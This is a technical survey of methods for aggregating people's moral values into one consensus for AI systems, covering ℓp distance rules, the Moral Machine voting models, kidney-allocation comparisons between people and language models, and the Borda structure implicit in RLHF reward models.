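At *p* = ∞ the method fixes only the entry with the widest disagreement. This is the permissive judgment on adoption, which ranges from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. The consensus value is the midpoint, −0.075, which is 0.775 away from both countries. Every other entry can take any value within 0.775 of every country's number without increasing the maximum distance. The religious judgment on adoption can therefore be anything from −0.235 to −0.055, and the religious judgment on divorce can be anything from −0.215 to 0.275. Because the range for divorce includes both negative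 and positive values, the method doesn't determine whether divorce promotes or demotes religiosity.

Because of this freedom, the two papers report different optimal values for the permissive judgment on divorce at *p* = ∞, 0.234 in the first and 0.159 in the second. A designer can remove the ambiguity by taking the midpoint of every entry, which the results for finite *p* approach as *p* grows. The 2024 figures match these midpoints up to rounding.

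Lera-Leri and colleagues say the case is a simplified illustration and isn't meant to give realistic insights about European values. One reason for caution is that the scores use the share of religious people in a country as its degree of preference. If half a country cares deeply about religion and the other half doesn't care at all, the country gets a score of 0.5, which means indifference, even if nobody in it is indifferent. The researchers also summarized each country before applying the exponent, so *p* = ∞ gives extra influence to unusual countries but not to unusual people within them.

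### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

The 2024 paper adds a case with individual people. In 2020, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six options for energy policy and explained their choices. From the explanations, researchers identified five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They then estimated a value system for each of 795 participants. Each system had a ranking of the values and a table of ones and zeros that showed which values were relevant to which option.

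| *p* | Rank of cost-effectiveness | Rank of nature | Rank of the other three | Relevance table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | All entries 0 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 to 2.91 | Entries from 0.004 to 0.452 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | All entries 0.5 |

At *p* = 2, each entry in the relevance table is the share of participants who linked that value to that option. Only 45.2% of participants made the most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge. At *p* = 1, the consensus is the median, which is 0 for every entry because no link had a majority, so no value counts as relevant to any option. At *p* = ∞, every entry is 0.5, because at least one person made each link and at least one didn't. Everyone is equally far from this consensus, and it contains no information about what anyone thinks. Any large survey with yes/no entries is likely to give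 the same result.

Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest weighing this trade-off between the average gap and the largest gap before choosing an exponent. For the relevance table, raising *p* from 1 to ∞ halves the largest gap, from 1 to 0.5, but the published shares imply that the average gap rises from about 0.09 to 0.5. The trade-off is much better for the ranking of values, where the largest gap falls from three places to two and the average gap grows by at most 8%.

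They also calculate a *transition point*, the exponent whose consensus is equally far from the results for *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞. It was about 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one, so the same exponent can represent a different compromise in each case. The transition point can also differ between the two matrices within one case. In the 2022 paper's calculation with population weights, *p* = 2.5 was closer to the *p* = ∞ result for judgments but closer to the *p* = 1 result for preferences.

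### Is p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian?

Both papers call *p* = 1 the utilitarian principle and *p* = ∞ the egalitarian one. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) traces these labels to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Rawls. The paper's example is a city choosing between a car park and a bike lane. If most residents drive, the car park produces more total welfare, but the bike lane helps the cyclists, who are the worst-off group.

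That example is about how a decision affects people's lives. An ℓ*p* distance measures how far a stance is from what people said, which reflects the effect on their lives only if their welfare depends on that distance. Suppose a gap of *g* reduces a person's welfare by *g*^*q* units. A utilitarian, who minimizes the total loss, should then choose *p* = *q*. With population weights, a European utilitarian who thought that losses grow with the cube of the gap would put religiosity first, while one who thought they grow in proportion to it would put permissiveness first. The label "utilitarian" therefore fits *p* = 1 only if losses are proportional to the gap, and the survey contains no evidence that they are.

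In moral questions, even the link between distance and welfare is doubtful. A ban on adoption may greatly harm a couple who want to adopt a child and not affect someone who disapproves, yet their views can be equally far from the consensus. Rawls's principle would also give priority to whoever has the worst life, while *p* = ∞ protects whoever has the most extreme opinion, even if that person is rich and powerful.

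*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends *p* = ∞ when a minority needs more influence, such as on a proposal to replace stairs with ramps, which matters greatly to a few people. But *p* = ∞ only helps those people if they hold an outlying view. If they score accessibility at 0.9, most residents score it at 0.7 and one resident scores it at −1, then *p* = ∞ gives the midpoint of the highest and lowest scores, −0.05, and the minority would have done better with the median, 0.7.

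The formula also takes the maximum over single entries rather than over people. Oddly, a stakeholder with a gap of 0.7 on one entry and none elsewhere therefore counts as worse off than one with gaps of 0.6 on every entry. Abia and colleagues instead measure how far each person's whole value system is from the consensus, then apply the exponent across people. A designer who wants to protect the person with the greatest overall disagreement needs this version.

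In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri try to base the exponent on stakeholders' principles instead of leaving the choice to the designer. They use the European Social Survey, in which people said whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards. They count agreement as support for egalitarianism and disagreement as support for utilitarianism, and arrive at *p* = 2.5. Of the 23 countries, 10 were closest to the resulting consensus, more than for any of the four alternatives. The median normalized distance was largest for the "egalitarian" consensus, at 0.651, compared with 0.318 at *p* = 1.

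However, their exponent is hard to read as the stakeholders' own choice. Wanting similar living standards doesn't imply wanting unusual views about tradition or pleasure to count for more. The calculation also doesn't depend on which principle people support. It combines the answers about principles once for each of many exponents, averages the results, and selects the exponent whose result is closest to that average. If every stakeholder switched from one principle to the other, each result would become its mirror image, and the same exponent would be closest.

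### When the parts don't fit together

Two people can agree that security is the most important value but disagree about whether carrying guns promotes or demotes it. Abia and colleagues point out that the consensus would still put security first, but with an interpretation that may match nobody's. If the two people score carrying guns as 1 and −1 for security, the mean is 0, so in the consensus the most important value has no bearing on guns. The researchers suggest leaving out a value when its interpretations differ too much, or splitting it into two, such as public and private security.

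Combining judgments and preferences separately causes a more serious problem. An example is Never, the policy of closing a threatening account and telling nobody. One stakeholder cares mainly about safety and thinks closing the account helps a little. The other cares mainly about privacy and approves of keeping the police out.

| | Importance of safety | Importance of privacy | Effect on safety | Effect on privacy | Overall score |
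|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The overall score is the sum of the policy's effects on each value, weighted by that value's importance. Trevorrow and Ajmeri turn a value system into a decision in the same way. Both stakeholders favour the policy, but an AI system with the average value system would reject it. Changing *p* from 2 to ∞ doesn't help, because both exponents give the same numbers when there are only two stakeholders.

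Cycles can also return. If three stakeholders rank three values in a circle and record each preference as 0 or 1, the median of each entry is the majority's answer on that pair, and the consensus preferences form the cycle described at the start. This can't happen in the European case because it has only two values. It can't happen in the Dutch case because each value gets a rank on a single scale, and numbers on a scale can't form a cycle. Salas-Molina and colleagues let the designer impose such conditions directly on the consensus, but this increases its distance from the stakeholders.

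Abia and colleagues propose *minimal decision divergence*, a principle that measures the distance between the decisions that two value systems lead to. In the example with two stakeholders, this would rule out the average, since another value system agrees with both stakeholders about the policy. The approach requires a lot of computation when there are many possible actions, and they expect designers would then have to work with a sample. It also needs a list of actions in advance, so a value system built for one purpose may suit another badly.

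### Several exponents at once

If stakeholders disagree about the exponent, a designer could minimize a sum of several ℓ*p* distances. Salas-Molina and colleagues found that simply adding them doesn't work. They used data from Lycksele in Sweden, where seven people who used a forest for recreation compared the importance of five criteria for a forest plan. The distance was about 184 at *p* = 1, which adds up every gap, and 4 at *p* = ∞, which counts only the largest gap. The *p* = 1 distance dominated the sum, so minimizing the sum gave the same result as using *p* = 1 alone.

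The proposed solution is to divide each distance by the smallest value it can reach on its own, so that the distances all start at a comparable size.

| Exponents | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| ∞ | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| 1 and ∞, simply added | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| 1 and ∞, rescaled | 1.13 | 4.00 |
| 1, 2 and ∞, rescaled | 1.15 | 4.00 |

The rescaled combination of 1 and ∞ has the same largest gap as *p* = ∞ alone, but little more than a third of the average gap. This is because *p* = ∞ does not determine most entries, and the solver had apparently returned poor values for them. Adding a second exponent produces better ones. A designer who wants to limit the largest gap should therefore not use *p* = ∞ without a tie-break of this kind.

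In this formula the weights still affect the consensus at *p* = ∞, because Salas-Molina and colleagues multiply each gap by the weight before raising it to the power *p*. If one stakeholder has a weight of 3 and answers 0.2, and another has a weight of 1 and answers 0.8, the consensus at *p* = ∞ is 0.35 instead of 0.5. At *p* = 2, the formula squares the weights and returns 0.26, while the ordinary weighted mean is 0.35. Whether population affects the consensus at *p* = ∞ therefore depends on where the designer puts the weight in the formula, not on egalitarianism.

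Exponents other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret. On the Swedish data, all values of *p* from 3 upwards gave similar results.

### Several agreements instead of one

All these methods return one value system even if the stakeholders fall into two distant camps. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let the stakeholders divide into groups with a consensus for each:

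1. Each stakeholder states how far an agreement may be from their own value system.
2. The program links any two stakeholders whose value systems differ by less than both of their tolerances.
3. Each stakeholder's current position moves a little towards those of their neighbours and a little back towards their original view.
4. The program cuts links between stakeholders who are now too far apart, adds links between those who have come close enough, and returns to step 3.

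Everyone in a connected group eventually has the same value system. Each judgment in it is a weighted mean of the members' judgments, where a person's weight is 1/(1 − *ω*)² and *ω* is the importance they give to the value concerned. In the paper's example, four friends score how safe it is to travel by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety an importance of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The second friend's score therefore has four times the weight of the first's. If the four formed a single group, they would agree on about 3.06, compared with a plain mean of 3.5.

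Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to data from the same two surveys, with 876 Dutch participants and 36 countries. They set four levels of tolerance at the first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum of the distances between participants. At these levels, the Dutch participants formed 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups. With eight groups, one group's first choice was for the municipality to become a national energy provider, which was another group's last choice. The countries formed 11, 2 and 1 groups at the first three levels.

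When the countries were split into two groups, one was mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and the other was mainly Western European. For religiosity, the agreed judgment on adoption was −0.62 in one group and 0.11 in the other. The paper assigns the higher scores to the more religious group, but the labels appear to be reversed, since permissive countries such as Sweden and Iceland gave the highest scores in the earlier data.

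Stakeholders were closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus at *p* = 1 or *p* = ∞. This is partly due to how the methods were compared, because smaller groups are easier to fit and the paper scores every method by squared gaps, which favours means over medians and midpoints. The researchers also assigned everyone the same tolerances instead of asking people what they would accept, so the number of groups depends on those tolerances as much as on the participants' willingness to compromise.

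Separate agreements are useful when an AI system can act differently for different groups. A municipality might adopt different energy policies in different districts, and a chatbot company might have a different rule for contacting the police in each country. Separate agreements don't help when a decision has to be the same for everyone. Also, a person whose tolerance is too small to join any group ends up with an agreement that includes only themselves.

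### Measuring distance between responses

Halpern (2021), in *Social choice using moral metrics*, compares moral systems by the responses they produce, without using stated values. Halpern represents a moral system by the probability of each response in each situation, since people don't always react to the same case in the same way. The designer supplies a weight for each situation and a distance between responses, and derives the distance between moral systems from them. Halpern argues that people are more likely to agree on how far apart two responses are than on how far apart two moral systems are.

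The weights can reflect how often a situation occurs, how important it is, or both, and this choice can matter more than the exponent. Suppose two stakeholders agree about vague violent talk, which makes up 99% of flagged conversations, but one would always report a specific threat to the police and the other never would. If the distance between these two responses is 1 and the designer weights situations by frequency, the stakeholders are only 0.01 apart. If the designer gives specific threats half the weight because of their importance, the stakeholders are 0.5 apart.

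Comparing responses avoids the case where two stakeholders support a policy and their average value system rejects it, because the designer never has to combine their reasons. But two people who would do the same thing in every listed situation for opposite reasons are at distance 0, so the designer can't tell that they might disagree in a situation that isn't on the list.

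## The Moral Machine data as a test case

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. It collects responses to particular cases instead of stated values, and Halpern's method compares this kind of data. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

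Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either way it would kill one group of characters and spare another, with one to five characters in each group. The 20 possible characters included a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the dilemmas covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men or women, young or old, fit or large, high or low status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. The website also varied whether a group was in the car or on the road, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and who would survive if the car stayed on course.

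### What people preferred, and where

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a gap between two probabilities. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. Since one group always survives and the other dies, respondents spared the young about 75% of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak. The official guidelines that a German ethics commission on automated driving issued in 2017 prohibit any distinction by age, so they conflict with the strong preference for sparing the young.

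The figure of 75% could mean that three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest never do, or that everyone spares the young three times out of four. Stakeholders disagree only in the first case. In the second, they all hold the same view but are unsure of it or apply it inconsistently.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and rescaled the nine preferences so that each had the same spread across countries. They then grouped the countries by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. This produced three clusters:

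- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young is much weaker.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It has a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit characters, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

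Countries that were culturally further from the United States in the World Values Survey also tended to differ more from it on the nine preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. But the choice to rescale the preferences affects these distances. After rescaling, a disagreement about whether to swerve can separate two countries as much as a disagreement about whether to save children, although people care far more about saving children.

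The participants chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues think they resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so an average that counts everyone equally gives the country with the most respondents over 4,000 times the influence of the country with the fewest. It is somewhat reassuring that splitting the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed the direction of a preference, though it could change the strength.

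### A model for each of 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build a system that could choose for the car. It works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The dataset had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.
2. A program learns a model of each voter's preferences.
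3. The program combines these models into one summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the summary model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

The program describes each outcome by a list *x* of 23 features: whether the group is in the car, whether it is crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and the total number. A voter *i* has a list of weights βᵢ, one per feature, and the outcome's score is the weighted sum βᵢ·*x*. To allow for inconsistent answers, the model adds normally distributed noise with a variance of ½ to every score. The voter then picks *x* over another outcome *z* with probability

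Φ(βᵢ·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

None of the features records whether the car has to swerve. If someone always wants the car to stay on course, their view is consistent, but the model can only fit their choices as noise or as preferences about other features.

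Fourteen answers are also very few for 23 weights. Many sets of weights will usually predict all of a voter's answers correctly, and multiplying such a set by ten improves the fit because it makes the predictions more certain, so there is no best fit unless the designer limits the size of the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

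### The distance hidden in an average

The summary model's weights are the mean of everyone's weights, β̄. Noothigattu and colleagues would have liked a model whose predicted rankings were as close as possible to the average of the voters' predicted rankings, but there was no simple way to calculate it. They used scores as a substitute and looked for the weights β whose noisy score for each outcome came closest to the mean of the voters' noisy scores. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It isn't a distance in the sense used here because it isn't symmetric. For an outcome *x*, it comes to

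a constant + (β̄·*x* − β·*x*)²,

which is smallest when β = β̄.

This proof gives little support to averaging, because the target was already an average. Since the mean is the *p* = 2 consensus, the car gets the stance with the smallest summed squared distance to the voters' stances. Noothigattu and colleagues justify the step by the need for a split-second decision. They don't argue that squared distance is the right way to measure moral disagreement.

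The choice can change who dies. Suppose three voters decide whether the car should spare a child or two elderly people:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference in favour of the child | 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.33 |
| Probability of choosing the child | 84% | 84% | 0.1% | 56% |

The summary model uses the mean score difference and spares the elderly people. Using the median difference, which is 1, would spare the child instead, as would averaging the voters' predicted choices.

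Voter 3 prevails because their weights are large. The noise is the same for everyone, so the model can represent someone who answers very consistently only by giving them large weights. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who apply a rigid rule than to people who hesitate, whether or not the rigid ones care more about the outcome. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton have studied how such averaging affects minorities when people report strategically.

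### Why the voting rules agree

The designer still has to pick a voting rule for the last step, and the rules in the earlier catalogue often disagree. Noothigattu and colleagues found that with a single summary model the choice hardly matters. They explain this using *swap-dominance*, where option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged.

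Suppose *a* has a higher score than *b* in the summary model, μₐ > μ_b, and take any two noisy scores *u* > *v*. The chance that *a* gets *u* and *b* gets *v*, divided by the chance of the reverse, is

exp(2(*u* − *v*)(μₐ − μ_b)),

which is greater than 1. Every ranking with *a* above *b* is therefore more probable than its counterpart, so *a* swap-dominates *b*.

Suppose a voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotone picks *b* but not *a*. Wherever a ranking with *a* above *b* is more common than its counterpart, exchange the two options in the surplus rankings. This only moves *b* up and *a* down, so *a* still loses. But the new profile is the old one with the names *a* and *b* exchanged, so a neutral rule must now pick *a*. This is a contradiction, so if the rule picks *b*, it must also pick *a*.

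Plurality, Borda, Maximin and Bucklin all meet these conditions, so the car can choose the outcome with the highest score without holding a vote. Under some rules, being among the winners means little. The Threshold rule, for example, makes every option tie because the noise gives every possible ranking some probability.

In the earlier group of nineteen stakeholders, no option swap-dominates another, and plurality, Borda and Kemeny pick three different winners. The summary model can't produce a group like that because all its rankings scatter around one central order. The rules agree under the summary model because averaging has already removed the kind of disagreement that leads them to different winners.

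With a single summary model, the winning outcome also stays the same when other outcomes become unavailable. Borda does not guarantee this. Suppose half the voters rank five outcomes *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Borda selects *x*, but if *u* and *v* become impossible, it selects *y*.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended this result to more rules, including Kemeny, Dodgson and Young. They use two weaker ideas of dominance. An option can beat another by majority, or it can be in the top place, the top two places, the top three and so on at least as often. The two can conflict, as with these eleven voters:

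| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats both B and C head to head by 6 to 5, so Kemeny and Dodgson pick A. But B has more first places than A, 5 to 4, and is in the top two more often, 9 to 8, so every scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place picks B. Fioravanti and colleagues proved that this conflict does not occur for a broad family of models with independent random scores, including the one fitted to the Moral Machine data. Under these models, both kinds of dominance give the same order, and all these rules pick the same winner.

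They conclude that a designer can justify the system's decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. That seems too generous. When every rule gives the same answer regardless of its merits, those merits don't explain the answer, and the designer still has to defend the average that produced it.

### How accurate the system is

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew, and tested averaging on both simulated and real data. In each case they counted how often the winner matched that of a slower method, which used the Borda count to combine the voters' individual models. The simulated tests in the table used five options per dilemma, and the learning tests used 20 voters.

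| Step | Data | Matching winners |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 features, 30 comparisons per voter | 84.3% |
| Learning | 10 features, 100 comparisons per voter | 92.4% |
| Learning | 20 features, 30 comparisons per voter | 74.6% |
| Learning | 20 features, 100 comparisons per voter | 88.2% |
| Averaging | Simulated voters, 10 features | Up to 93.9% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine, 2 options | 98.2% |
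| Averaging | Moral Machine, 10 options | 95.1% |

The two Moral Machine figures show that averaging rarely changes the Borda winner among the fitted models, but not that those models match what people think. The real data had fewer comparisons and more features than even the hardest simulated test. In simulation, doubling the number of voters to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3% with 10 features and 30 comparisons. But even a million voters can't correct an error that all the models share, such as the missing feature for swerving.

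Models of individual voters can be better when the stakeholders are fewer and more committed. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends donated food to organizations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices.

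### Borda voting among moral principles

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the same website's data to let principles vote instead of people. They selected 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas and scored how often each person's choices fitted six principles:

- Save the most lives, counting animals.
- Save the most human lives.
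- Save the most years of human life.
- Sacrifice the people in the car and not pedestrians.
- Do the same, but if that is impossible, don't swerve.
- Save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

Each principle received delegates in an imaginary parliament of 100, in proportion to its average score. The parliament voted on each dilemma by majority, by Borda count, or by letting the largest group of delegates decide. Under the Borda count, delegates gave each outcome 1, 0 or −1 points, so delegates whose principle favoured neither outcome could abstain.

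Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda seemed effective on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about 1 principle. They declined to call Borda better than the other methods, even if the difference was statistically significant. A good average is weak evidence that the car will behave acceptably in an unusual case. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers define the principles.

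The third principle shows how much a definition can matter. Kuilman and colleagues assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and old people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. A child then has 75 years left and an old person 25, so one child counts as much as three old people. If they had assumed a lifespan of 80, one child would count as much as three and a half. The list of principles matters too. Three of the six favour saving more lives or more years, so their delegates often vote together, and splitting one of them into two similar principles would give that side more delegates. Virtue ethics has no delegates because the researchers couldn't turn it into a formula.

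The experiment also couldn't test Borda's main advantage, which is that it counts delegates' second and third choices. Each dilemma has only two outcomes, so Borda reduces to a majority vote among the delegates who don't abstain.

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) avoids voting at run time by extracting a readable rule from people's answers. For instance, the rule for a robot caregiver is to tell a doctor that a patient has refused medication if accepting the refusal would cause any harm or lose the patient a substantial benefit. The program looks for a rule that fits every example, which requires agreement on the right action in each one. Where the public disagrees, the designer has to settle the disagreement first, so the method doesn't remove the need for aggregation.

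### Forced choices and changing answers

Moral Machine respondents couldn't abstain, toss a coin or suggest another option. They also knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car would have to work with probabilities. A designer can learn from the answers which of two certain deaths people find less bad, but not how much risk to a passenger they would accept to protect a pedestrian.

The data also can't show whether people would give the same answer twice. The website draws most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone sees the same one again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this with decisions about who should receive a donor kidney. Participants chose between patients on ten occasions over two weeks, and saw some of the pairs again with the features in a different order. The paper found instability in their choices, and warns that AI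 tools built on models of people's preferences may not match those people's moral values.

A changed answer can be a slip or a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes an experiment that can help tell them apart. People took part in five sessions, up to three days apart, and six of the kidney choices appeared twice in every session. If someone contradicts themselves within a session, they probably slipped or were unsure. If they answer consistently within each session but differently between sessions, they may have changed their mind.

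Unstable answers make any distance measure less reliable. If someone gives their less usual answer to a yes/no question 10% of the time, two of their answers to that question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If they take a survey of 100 such questions twice, the expected Hamming distance between their two sets of answers is 18.

In a large group, random slips don't usually reverse a majority, but they shrink it. If a quarter of all answers to a question are slips, the expected margin halves. This matters for linked questions, because the median rule restores coherence by overruling the majorities with the smallest total margin. It will therefore tend to overrule the majority on the question where people slip most often, even if their considered views on it are nearly unanimous.

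### People and language models choosing kidney patients

Kidney data suit distance methods better than the Moral Machine data do because each person can compare every pair in a short list. Freedman and colleagues had 289 people make all 28 comparisons between eight types of patient. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or often, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. They converted the answers into weights, which they used to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that they value the young patient nine times as much.

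Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put the same comparisons to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, 30 times each. They ordered the patient types by win rate, the share of comparisons each type won. If every participant's choices form a ranking, this is the Borda order. For the models, they also calculated the Kemeny order.

People put young, rare drinkers first and old, frequent drinkers last. In between they usually put age before drinking, although they ranked a healthy old patient who rarely drank above a young one who drank often and had had cancer. Counting swaps between the published orders shows how far each model is from people's win-rate order, out of a possible 28:

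| Language model | Swaps, using the model's win-rate order | Swaps, using the model's Kemeny order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 3 |

Choosing Kemeny or win rate makes no difference for six of the nine models. But Gemma's ranking matches people's exactly under Kemeny and is two swaps away under win rate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's matches only under win rate. The method can also change the description of a model's moral priorities. Under Kemeny, Claude 3.5 Haiku puts rare drinkers ahead of frequent drinkers whatever their age, but under win rate it makes an exception for a healthy young patient.

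People and models can rank options in a similar order even when their answers vary by very different amounts. In a separate set of 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models in the published comparison. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when they could, whereas people did so in most kinds of case. A designer who filled a profile with a model's repeated answers, as a cheap substitute for a survey, would therefore find far too little disagreement, and the nearest stance would look much closer to everyone's views than it was.

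Dickerson and colleagues found that the models' choices were closest to people's when one patient was clearly the better choice. When people were divided, most models often preferred the patient the majority rejected. Additional training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy at predicting individual choices from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The training also made the models toss coins more often, but over 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice.

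### Which distances researchers have compared

These works cover only a small part of the choices that the earlier sections described:

| Data | Methods used | Comparisons these works don't make |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, countries | Euclidean distance on rescaled preferences | Other distances, or no rescaling |
| Moral Machine, 1.3 million fitted models | Mean weights, checked against Borda | Median (*p* = 1) or midpoint (*p* = ∞) of the weights |
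| Moral Machine, six principles | Borda, majority and largest group | Kemeny, or any rule on more than two options |
| Kidney choices by language models | Win rate and Kemeny | Other consensus classes |
| Kidney choices by people | Win rate | Kemeny |

Moral Machine participants saw different dilemmas, so a researcher would have to use fitted models to predict most of two people's answers before counting the swaps between their rankings. Comparing the median and the mean of the 1.3 million sets of weights would be much easier, but the result would depend on how the designer limited the size of the weights.

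The most direct test would use the comparisons of kidney patients made by 289 people. Eight types of patient have only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer could calculate the total swap distance for every one almost instantly. Repeating the calculation with the maximum distance instead of the sum would show whether protecting the person furthest from the consensus changes which patient gets the kidney.

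## Distance minimization inside language-model training

The companies that build chatbots collect comparisons too, but between answers instead of patients or car crashes. The usual procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People, called annotators, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A program fits a *reward model* to these choices. It gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*).
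3. The company trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

For the second step, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It works like the models of individual Moral Machine voters, but with a slightly different curve: an annotator prefers *y* to *z* with probability

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

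Fitting one set of scores to all the annotators makes sense if they are judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes. If they disagree about what a good answer is, no single set of scores describes them all, and the fitted scores are a compromise.

### The Borda theorem

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that that compromise is the Borda rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the pool used for comparisons. The paper's theorem is that the fitted rewards rank the answers exactly by Borda score, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

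The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, a small change in *r*(*y*) brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*.

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for *y*, and it rises whenever *r*(*y*) does. Since the same increasing function links reward to predicted win rate for every answer, an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results contains this equation, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

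Suppose the nineteen stakeholders from the catalogue of voting rules are annotators, and A, B and C are answers. The best-fitting rewards are then about −0.21 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.07 for C.

| | B preferred to A | C preferred to A | B preferred to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 63.2% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Fitted model | 58.8% | 57.0% | 51.8% |

The model gets each pair wrong but matches each answer's average win rate. B has the highest average, 55.3% in both rows, so it gets the top reward even though most annotators prefer C.

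If each annotator has a consistent ranking and the program compares all answers equally often, the top-scoring answer is the ordinary Borda winner, which is also the answer that needs the fewest swaps in the annotators' rankings to become everyone's favourite. Standard training thus contains a distance rule that its designers did not select. By choosing a formula for noise in annotators' judgments, they also committed to unanimity as the consensus, swaps as the distance and addition as the norm.

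*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count's result looks wrong. Two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although blue is the favourite of a majority. But nobody ranks red last, and two people rank blue last. Whether that counts in red's favour depends on how much a designer values broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that Borda can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

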